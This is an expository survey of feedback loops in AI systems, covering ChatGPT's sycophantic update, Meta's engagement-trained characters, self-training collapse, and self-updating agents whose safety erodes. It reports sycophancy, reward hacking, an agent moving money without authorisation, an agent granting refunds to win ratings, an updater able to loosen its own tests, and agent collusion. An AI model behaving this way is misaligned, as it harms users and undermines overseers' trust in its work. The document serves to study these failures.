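Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, the small group that tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

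In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account, OpenAI added that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain even small updates publicly.

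The A/B tests may have favoured the update because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users rate flattering replies highly, a test based on ratings and return visits will tend to favour a flattering model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going.

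This episode involved one update and its reversal, not a measured divergence over many rounds, and neither account gives figures for how sycophantic any version was. The drift may have begun earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. The correction came from outside the training loop, when users complained loudly and staff overruled the metrics within days.

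The episode confirmed in a real product that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic and that ordinary evaluations can miss the change, as the simulations had found. It did not show whether training singles out susceptible users. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later in 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. The estimate does not show whether the model treated these users differently, or whether training caused it to. Meta's experiment with heart reactions suggests that when rewards for helpfulness and safety stay in place, the effects are milder than in the simulations, mostly cheerfulness and needless farewells. However, Han and colleagues looked mainly at tone and did not report a test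 for targeted manipulation.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of such a loop over many rounds. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

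The stated goal was engagement. After each release, the team sampled conversations, and trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team trained reward models on these rankings and used the models to select training examples and to score replies during reinforcement learning. It then compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth was the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active, and depth was the average activity among users who were active at all.

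Before release, the team also measured two win rates, one for user traffic and one for internal traffic from staff and contractors. Each was the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
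| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% | −5.8 |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | −2.1 |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 2.8 |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% | 27.0 |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 1.5 |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 10.8 |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 5.4 |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight deployed versions improved both depth and breadth. Their figures support this for depth, although the gains for versions 8 and 9 were within the margin of error. Breadth fell slightly in version 8, also within the margin of error, and hardly changed in versions 12 and 15.

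Version 12 is a clear case of over-optimisation. It had the highest win rate on user traffic, but on internal traffic it lost to its predecessor more often than it won, and active users then did less with it. Reward models trained on different data should both score real improvements highly but have different errors, so a chatbot that exploits one model's errors is unlikely to score well on the other. A wide gap between their scores can therefore warn an operator before release. This check fails when both models have the same error. If users and annotators all enjoy flattery, for example, a more flattering chatbot will raise both win rates.

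After version 12, the team adopted a ceiling of 65% for win rates, with 60% as the ideal. This limits the step size, because win rates become a less reliable measure as a new version moves further from the old one. The paper states that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic with the main type of reward model, and the largest gain in breadth of any version. A second type, which compares two replies directly, put its win rate at 64.0%. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, before the rule existed, and did very well. The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more cleanly than the ceiling does, but with only one failure among eight releases, neither rule has been tested much.

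The paper also shows how quickly a reward model goes out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the reply annotators preferred 61% of the time in live chats from the September batch, but only 50% to 51% of the time in the October to December batches, which is about chance. Retraining on each new batch restored some accuracy. The chatbot had changed over those months, but the users and characters may have changed too, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to the feedback loop. Fresh data also helped in training the chatbot itself. In an A/B test, a version trained on prompts from the latest model's traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on prompts from older models.

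### Why thumbs-up predictors were unfit for direct training

Meta's team also trained models to predict users' own reactions, including thumbs-up and whether a user would carry on talking. Their verdicts largely agreed with the annotators' reward model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for reasons that lie in how people give ratings:

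- Users seldom rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. The Cursor coding model described earlier drifted the opposite way, towards too many questions, because its reward penalised bad edits.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes. The team linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it is the same quirk that produced the farewells in Meta's experiment with hearts.
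- Some types of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of positive and negative ratings from others. A predictor can score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy may reward a mediocre reply, and the predictor then learns to detect the earlier mood.

After version 12, the team used these predictors only as extra scores when choosing among candidate replies for the training set. This applies weaker pressure because the chatbot imitates the selected replies and is not trained directly to raise the predicted rating, but it still rewards whatever the predictors score highly.

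### Is the process self-correcting?

Nie and colleagues argue that their process corrects itself, because undesirable changes disappeared within a few versions. Three results support this. On internal tests, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. Replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Engagement recovered immediately after version 12 failed.

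But people did much of the correcting. Staff tracked refusals and formatting separately from the reward, and when they thought the model was using too many emojis, they changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. A loop that includes attentive operators may well correct itself, but another of the team's experiments suggests that it might not without them. The team removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Some of those turns came from previous versions of the chatbot, so a habit can pass from one version to the next without being rewarded.

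Some scores that the team had less reason to protect did not recover. Accuracy on MBPP, a set of programming problems, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. That drop hardly matters for a social chatbot, but it shows that staff corrected the qualities they were trying to protect and could leave others to drift.

Engagement itself is the harder case because it is the target. If a version makes people talk more by flattering them or making them dependent, the A/B test records an improvement, so the process doesn't correct the problem. The 65% ceiling doesn't prevent this, because it limits each step but not the total change over many steps. In the warmth example, small steps led to the same useless end point as larger ones would have, only more slowly. The team tracked safety violations and preachy replies but published no measures of sycophancy, dependence or users' well-being.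 It counted the rise in replies with positive sentiment, from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, as an improvement. That rise could also be an early sign of flattery, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which it is.

A seven-day test would miss harm that builds up slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, so this does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes. Still, more activity per user, which Meta's depth measure counts as success, is poor evidence that users are better off.

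## Models and agents that update themselves during use

For every chatbot update described so far, a team chose the training data and decided whether to release the result. Other systems change during use, without a developer approving each change. An image classifier may adjust its weights after each batch of photographs, and an assistant may rewrite its own instructions after each task. User approval can drive these updates, but often the system generates the feedback itself, for example from its confidence or from how often its answers agree with one another.

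### Raising confidence without labels

A classifier trained on clear photographs does worse in fog. Test-time adaptation means updating it on the foggy photographs as they arrive, although nobody labels them. A widely used method, Tent, takes the entropy of the model's predictions as its performance signal. If p is the probability that the model gives to a class, the entropy is

H = −Σ p·ln p,

summed over the classes. It is 0.67 for a 60–40 split between two classes, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and zero for complete certainty. After each batch, Tent adjusts a small set of parameters, which rescale and shift the values inside the network, in the direction that lowers the entropy. This can help at first, because a decent classifier tends to be surer of the images it gets right.

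But entropy measures only how sure a prediction is. With two classes, write z for the log-odds of the first class, ln(p/(1 − p)). One step of gradient descent on the entropy gives

z(t+1) = z(t) + η·p(1 − p)·z(t).

The model is undecided at z = 0, a fixed point with a loop gain of 1 + η/4. This gain exceeds 1 for every positive step size η, so any initial leaning grows, whether it is right or wrong.

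The images also share parameters. Suppose three photographs have log-odds of 1, 1 and −1 for "cat" (probabilities of 73%, 73% and 27%), and the third shows a dog. If the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to all three log-odds, minimizing entropy increases the shift, because the two cats outweigh the dog. Once the dog's log-odds pass zero, increasing the shift lowers the entropy of all three predictions. The model ends up classifying everything as a cat with almost complete confidence, and its entropy is close to the lowest possible value.

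Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how well published methods avoid this. They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another, as when fog turns to rain. They held the difficulty constant within each stream, so harder images could not explain a fall in accuracy. By their definition, a method had collapsed once it did worse than the original model left alone. These are some of the average accuracies:

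| Method | Usual test | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Renormalising each batch | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

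ETA is a version of entropy minimisation that ignores uncertain predictions and those similar to the average of its past predictions. It did very well on the usual test, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on the medium and hard streams. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. Its accuracy did not collapse on this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model.

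RDumb is ETA, except that it restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. With the vision transformer, it scored 50.2%. Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA peaks after only about 12,500 images and declines more slowly than it rose. In a separate tuning test, accuracy stayed at about 46% to 47% for reset intervals between 500 and 2,000 steps, but was 42% with resets every 125 steps.

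The method in the second row of the table has no feedback loop. It recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal values for each batch and carries nothing over to the next, so errors cannot build up. It did worse than RDumb but much better than most of the elaborate methods.

Press and colleagues also found that the weights kept growing under entropy minimisation. Weight growth would be a poor warning sign, however, because it became explosive only after accuracy had collapsed.

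### Slow teachers and frozen teachers

A popular alternative to resetting uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the teacher's predictions. After each step, the teacher's new weights are β times its old weights plus (1 − β) times the student's. β is usually set to 0.999, so the teacher changes slowly. CoTTA, whose collapse is shown in the table above, uses this method.

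*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows why the slow teacher only delays the buildup of errors. After n steps, the original weights make up a share β^n of the teacher, and past versions of the student make up the rest. With β at 0.999, the original weights' share falls to half after about 700 steps and to 1% after about 4,600. By then the teacher has absorbed the student's mistakes, so it gives worse guidance, and the student makes more mistakes.

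They compared the usual teacher with one that never changes (β = 1), using only the basic training objectives of two published methods:

| Objective and teacher | Usual test | Same test repeated 20 times | Long streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Match the teacher's predictions, slow teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Match the teacher's predictions, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
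| Match internal features, slow teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Match internal features, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The two kinds of teacher perform almost the same on the usual test. In an experiment with CoTTA, an even slower teacher, with β at 0.9999, still beat the frozen one after 20 repetitions of the test but had fallen far behind it by 100. A frozen teacher's original mistakes persist but don't compound. The student can outperform the frozen teacher, and did so clearly with the second objective.

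*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy or the distribution of its predictions drifts too far, instead of at fixed intervals as in RDumb. This raised accuracy by two to three percentage points over RDumb in nine runs of a million images each.

All these experiments measured accuracy throughout a stream of images, so they directly show instability over many rounds. But the images were ordinary photographs with artificial corruptions, and none of the figures comes from a deployed product.

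### Rewarding the majority answer

A language model can learn from the agreement among its own answers. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and co-authors introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model answers each unlabelled question many times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and training rewards every attempt that gave it. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, TTRL roughly tripled the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters. A model trained this way could become more accurate than its own original majority vote.

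In a hypothetical example of where such gains can come from, a model answers ten questions with two plausible answers each. It picks the right answer 60% of the time on seven questions and 40% of the time on the other three, so its average accuracy is 54%. With enough attempts, the majority answer is right on the seven and wrong on the three. If training makes the model always give the majority answer, accuracy rises to 70% without any labels, but the model is then rewarded for answering the other three questions wrong every time.

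A real model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training on one question can improve its answers to others. This is how its accuracy can exceed that of the original majority vote. But shared weights also make it possible for the model to earn the reward without solving anything, since a model that gave the same answer to every question would always match its own majority vote.

Sheikh Shafayat and co-authors trained for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also from 2025. At first, majority-vote training improved both the model's reasoning and the quality of its votes. Later, the model learned to maximise the reward without answering correctly, and its accuracy collapsed suddenly and completely. Taking the votes from a fixed earlier version of the model made training more stable, as the frozen teacher did for image classifiers. The collapse is again instability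 over many rounds, so early gains are weak evidence of what longer training will do.

A model can also generate its own training tasks, as in Absolute Zero, where one model alternates between writing coding tasks and solving them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran this method on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and checked every ten steps how often they responded safely to harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout, although the training targeted only coding accuracy. Further safety training raised one such model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

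### One update cycle of an agent with frozen weights

An agent that calls another company's model over the internet usually cannot change the model's weights, but it can change the harness around the model, which consists of the prompt, stored memories, reusable skills and the controller code that connects them.

*Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should manage their own updates. It illustrates one cycle with an agent that reads server logs and reports, for each service, the time within which 95% of requests finish. The agent's reports fail when a software update renames a field and nests it inside another.

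While working, the agent treats its harness as read-only and records what happens. A separate updating process then examines the failed runs and traces the failures to the outdated description of the log format. It plans which files to edit, writes a small adapter for the new format, corrects the description and adds a test. It then runs the new and old tests. If they all pass, it commits the change; otherwise it leaves the harness unchanged. A log of every proposed edit lets people audit and undo the changes.

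The final check matters most for stability, because a rejected update cannot affect later ones. But it protects only what the tests cover. In this design, the updating process may also edit the test files, so if it loosened a test, more of its own changes would pass. Lin and colleagues allow for human review at this point.

### What agents keep when their work changes

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what three updating methods retained as the tasks changed. ReasoningBank writes a note about each finished task and retrieves the note that best matches the next task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and controller code, and keeps only edits that improve results on a validation set of current tasks.

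The agents, all built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, worked through four streams of tasks divided into blocks of 50, with one kind of task per block. In one stream, only the database changed from block to block. In another, the tools stayed the same but the correct procedure changed. The third switched between simulated science experiments, tool use and database queries, and the fourth combined all these shifts. The agents learned whether each task had succeeded but were not told when the kind of task changed.

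After each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds that had not come up yet. They compared its results with those of the starting harness, which succeeded on 62% of tasks on average. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over the four streams. For each kind of task, the last column adds the harm done before that kind's block to the forgetting after it.

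| Method | Gain right after a task's own block | Gain at the end of the stream | Loss during other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

All three methods therefore left the agents somewhat better than when they started. GEPA produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. Its strategy section applies to every task, so a rule learned from one kind of work affects all the others.

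The most striking loss came when similar requests called for opposite behaviour. In the first block of the second stream, some requests lacked necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next block, the requests were complete and needless questions counted against it. GEPA's gain on incomplete requests fell from 15.5 points after the first block to 2.5 after the second. The agent's rate of asking for details on those requests rose to 29.8%, then fell to 11.2%.

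ReasoningBank kept its old notes but often retrieved the wrong ones, because the two kinds of request used almost the same wording. By the end, it retrieved a note from the block where asking a clarifying question was wrong for 52% of incomplete requests, and its gain on incomplete requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5.

Meta-Harness looked stable in the first two streams mainly because it rejected half or more of the proposed edits. But checking edits on current tasks does not protect performance on earlier ones. In the fourth stream, the agent had learned to ask for missing details, but Meta-Harness then accepted an edit that told it to call tools immediately. After that, the agent asked for details on 8.5% of incomplete requests, down from 60.8%.

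The agent did not always forget. In the third stream, where the work moved between very different domains, GEPA added new sections to its prompt and kept the old ones word for word, and the agent forgot nothing. In the fourth stream, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034. Its four-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end.

These time series are short, with two to four measurements after the start. They show that updates for one kind of work can undo updates for another, which is different from a deviation that amplifies itself. The researchers fixed the order of the tasks in advance, so an agent's actions could not affect which task came next.

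### How repeated summaries distort a memory

An agent's memory can drift when the agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they like mildly spicy food. To save space, the assistant summarises its notes, and the entry becomes "likes spicy food". The next summary is based on that entry, not on the conversation, and changes it to "loves very spicy food". The assistant then suggests wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli.

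Small errors can add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of dropping the word "mildly", the word would have only a 12% chance of lasting through 20 rewrites. Once it is gone, the assistant can't recover it from the memory. The assistant can also add to the error through its own actions, for instance by ordering a hotter dish and recording the order as further evidence of the user's taste.

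Lam and colleagues propose keeping the original conversations in a log that the agent cannot alter, and periodically correcting the agent's memory against that log. If each rewrite of the memory adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites can add up to Tε. Correcting the memory every N rewrites limits the total error to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. Their paper supports this with a proof sketch but no experiment.

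Stored preferences can distort an agent's actions even without repeated rewriting. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the settings agents chose for tool calls under three conditions: no memory, a neutral memory, and a memory of preferences that could bias the choice. In every model tested, agents chose worse settings more often with the biasing memory than with the neutral one. The paper compares these conditions at a single moment, so it does not show whether settings drift over time.

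In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured memories over many updates, though for problem-solving rather than preferences. In the cleanest experiment, they took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. Because the solutions were the same, the repeated revision must have caused the drop.

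The researchers also let four models manage their own memories over 400 steps, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so some decline from the peak is expected. Luck is less likely to explain the results of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both ended ten points below their accuracy without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory at the end.

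To separate the causes, a further test varied how GPT-5.4 could update its entries. After 400 steps, accuracy was 43.2% under the normal procedure, in which the model rewrote entries in place. It was 64.0% when the model could add and delete entries but not rewrite them, 70.0% when it could only add entries without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% when the raw records of past attempts were kept. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw records cannot accumulate indefinitely, so agents will eventually need some way to condense them.

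### Safety before and after an agent updates itself

An agent can get better at its work and less safe at the same time. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies but only 54.4% with them in its prompt, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

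This before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether a fourth round would have made things worse. The baseline had no memory at all, so some of the change might come from adding any long text about coding to the prompt.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had software optimise an agent's workflow for success at ordinary programming over 20 iterations. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three solutions and combined them, and the combining step tended to choose the most detailed one, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. The safety figures again cover only the first and last versions.

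In one customer service simulation, an agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, saved its experiences and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. A single event can therefore turn such a loop harmful, but this was one simulated scenario with only ten questions per check.

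### Abandoning a useful tool

An agent can also learn the wrong habit from easy successes. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let agents solve mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 units from their reward, or by reasoning directly, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of success by about 42 percentage points on a simple problem, or 10 on a hard one.

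The researchers first gave the agents up to five rounds of simple problems, with their past choices and rewards in the prompt, and then tested them on hard problems. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use the tool, one from pairs of good and bad responses (DPO) and one from rewards (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy after five rounds |
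|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Avoiding the tool made sense on the simple problems, but the agents wrongly carried the habit over to the hard ones. The versions trained to use the tool started ahead of the untrained one but finished slightly behind it. Tool use in the GRPO version fell after every round, including the last. In GPT-4.1-mini, it dropped by about 11 points after the first round and then stayed roughly level, so the loop seems to have settled at a worse point rather than run away.

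In another of their experiments, eight agents each decided whether to collude in each of three rounds, and saw what the others had done. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, so colluding paid on average only if success was more likely than not. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged others and collusion spread, but when it took six or eight, early failures discouraged them and collusion often almost died out.

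The effects of training against misconduct sometimes lasted. In a six-round bargaining game, agents trained with DPO to stick to their assigned side kept doing so, while GPT-4.1-mini and untrained Qwen3-4B broke from theirs more often as the game went on.

### Pairing agents that update with agents that do not

When an agent scores lower after updating itself, the cause may be a harder test rather than a harmful update. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests to pairs of agents, one that had updated itself and one that had not, to separate these causes. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, finances and health records.

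Each of 48 sequences began with five ordinary tasks, during which one agent could update its instructions, memory or tools. It received feedback on whether it had completed each task but none on safety. The researchers then switched updating off and ran five safety tests, all of which an agent could complete safely. Other language models judged the results.

There were 720 safety tests across three models. Agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for agents that had not. The updated agents failed on safety in 316 cases (43.9%). The others had no safety failures because the researchers used software to search for cases in which the updated agent failed and the other stayed safe, so the contrast overstates the effect.

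The full set of candidate tests from the search gives a fairer comparison. Across 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the agents that had not been updated failed 833 times (24%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, and only the other agent failed in 242. Updating seems to have made unsafe behaviour more common by about eight percentage points, rather than 44. These rates come from tests that software kept revising to provoke failures, so they don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

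In the selected cases, agents that changed their tools failed in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for agents that changed their instructions and 37% for those that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked to, and later used it in a case where those details should have been removed by default. Because such a fault is in the tool's code, the agent's reasoning can look harmless when it uses the tool. The researchers ran the safety tests only after the updates had ended, so *SEABENCH* shows a difference between updated and fixed agents but not a trend over many rounds.

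### Loops that run through the world

An agent can enter a feedback loop without changing its weights or its harness. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes such loops, which can occur within a single deployment. The agent's actions change the world, the agent then reads the changed world, and what it reads influences its next action. Pan and co-authors use the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where this loop makes the agent increasingly effective at pursuing its goal while causing harmful side effects.

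In one kind of feedback loop, an agent's earlier outputs influence its later ones. For example, an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter looks up its earlier posts and how well they did, then writes a new one. In experiments, the posts became more engaging over successive rounds but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity.

In the other version, feedback changes the agent's plan. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill gets an error message because the account holds too little money, so it moves money from another account without the user's authorisation. This change of plan follows a single obstacle, whereas the trend in the posts appears over repeated rounds. A safety test that gives the agent one prompt and checks one reply would miss both, because the harmful step comes only after the agent receives feedback from its environment.

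## Several learning systems that respond to one another

When several systems learn from the same part of the world, each one's output affects the others' performance signal. Farina and Perdomo cite navigation apps, whose routing recommendations jointly shape commute times. Such systems can be unstable together even if each is stable alone, as with the two video services described earlier.

### How influence adds up

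Suppose several apps forecast the delay on the same road. Drivers avoid the road when a forecast is high, so raising one app's forecast by a minute cuts the actual delay by 0.3 minutes. An app that retrains alone has a loop gain of −0.3, and its forecast settles quickly. If five such apps retrain on the same recorded delays, they all make the same new forecast. Each extra minute in that forecast cuts the next delay by 1.5 minutes, so the loop gain is −1.5 and the swings grow with each retraining.

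In general the gain is −L, where L is the sum of the apps' influences. The number of apps affects the gain only through this sum. If five apps evenly divide the drivers one app used to serve, each has a fifth of the old influence and L stays the same. L grows when new apps reach new drivers or when more drivers follow the forecasts.

Smaller steps help the forecasts settle. If each app moves its forecast a share η of the way towards the latest recorded delay, each round multiplies the apps' common deviation by 1 − η(1 + L). The forecasts settle if η is below 2/(1 + L), which is 1.54 for one app, 0.8 for five and 0.29 for twenty. Each round also multiplies the differences between the apps by 1 − η, whatever the value of L, because all the apps move towards the same number. Learning from a shared signal therefore makes their forecasts move together, so their influences add up fully.

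Systems often influence one another unequally. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) assigns each pair of systems a coefficient that measures how much a change in one model disturbs the gradient that the other trains on. The ratio of this coefficient to the curvature of the second system's loss limits how far that system's refitted model can move in response, as in the theorem for a single model. If all the eigenvalues of the matrix of these ratios have magnitudes below 1, joint retraining converges.

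One system's influence on another adds to the gain only if the effects return to the first system. Suppose two services each have a gain of 0.5 on their own predictions, A responds to B at a rate p, and B responds to A at a rate q. The largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(pq). With p and q both at 0.6, it is 1.1, as in the earlier example of two video services. If B does not respond to A, q is zero and the largest eigenvalue is 0.5, however strongly A responds to B.

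### Chaos among forecasters

The navigation apps follow a linear rule, so they can settle, oscillate or diverge, but they cannot become chaotic. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied learners whose models stay within bounds and who all predict the same outcome by linear regression. Each model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each agent's model pushes the outcome in the opposite direction from its prediction, in proportion to that agent's influence. In each round, the agents multiply every weight by an exponential factor that depends on its gradient and the step size, then rescale the weights to add up to 1 again.

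With two features, a model comes down to one number, the weight p on the first feature. If all the agents start with the same model and use the same step size, then

p(t+1) = p(t) / [p(t) + (1 − p(t))·exp(α(p(t) − β))].

Here β is the stable model and α is proportional to η(1 + L). Near β, the loop gain is 1 − αβ(1 − β).

In Piliouras and Yu's simulations, β is 0.7 and α is 20η(1 + L), where η is the step size and L is the agents' total influence, so the gain is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). If the step size is 0.05 and each agent has an influence of 1, the models settle with eight agents, when the gain is −0.89, but not with nine, when it is −1.10. At a total influence of 14, Piliouras and Yu found chaotic behaviour in both the models and their squared errors. The chaos persisted when the agents estimated their gradients from small samples.

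They proved that, for any given influences and under some technical conditions, the models converge if every agent's step is small enough, even if the agents use different steps and start from different models. The point they converge to is both stable and optimal in this setting. They also proved that for any fixed step size shared by all agents, however small, the system with two features becomes chaotic once the total influence is large enough, whether that influence comes from many agents or one dominant agent. The results are compatible because the safe step size depends on the total influence. In the example above, a firm's step that is safe with seven competitors becomes unsafe with eight, even though the firm has changed nothing.

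The convergence result depends on predictions pushing the outcome in the opposite direction. If they reinforced the outcome with a total gain above 1, small steps would only slow the divergence, as they do for a single model. The proof of chaos also assumes that all the agents start from identical models, the case in which their models stay identical.

### Two autobidders

An autobidder often controls one number, a multiplier m, and bids m times its estimate of what each item is worth to the advertiser. The advertiser might ask for as many purchases as possible at no more than $2 each. After rescaling the values, any such target requires the autobidder to pay no more in total than the items are worth. The performance signal is the slack, the value won minus the payments. The autobidder raises m when the slack is positive and lowers it when negative.

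Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, analyse a market with two autobidders and two items. Each bidder values its favourite item at v = 2 and the other at 1. The highest bidder wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. If both use the same multiplier, each wins its favourite at a price of m, which is the rival's bid. The slack is then v − m, and one natural update rule is

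m(t+1) = m(t)·exp(η(v − m(t))).

The fixed point is m = v = 2, where each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth. The loop gain there is 1 − ηv. Starting from a multiplier of 1, four step sizes give:

| Step size η | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.46 | 1.63 | 2.28 | 1.78 | 2.17 | 1.86 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
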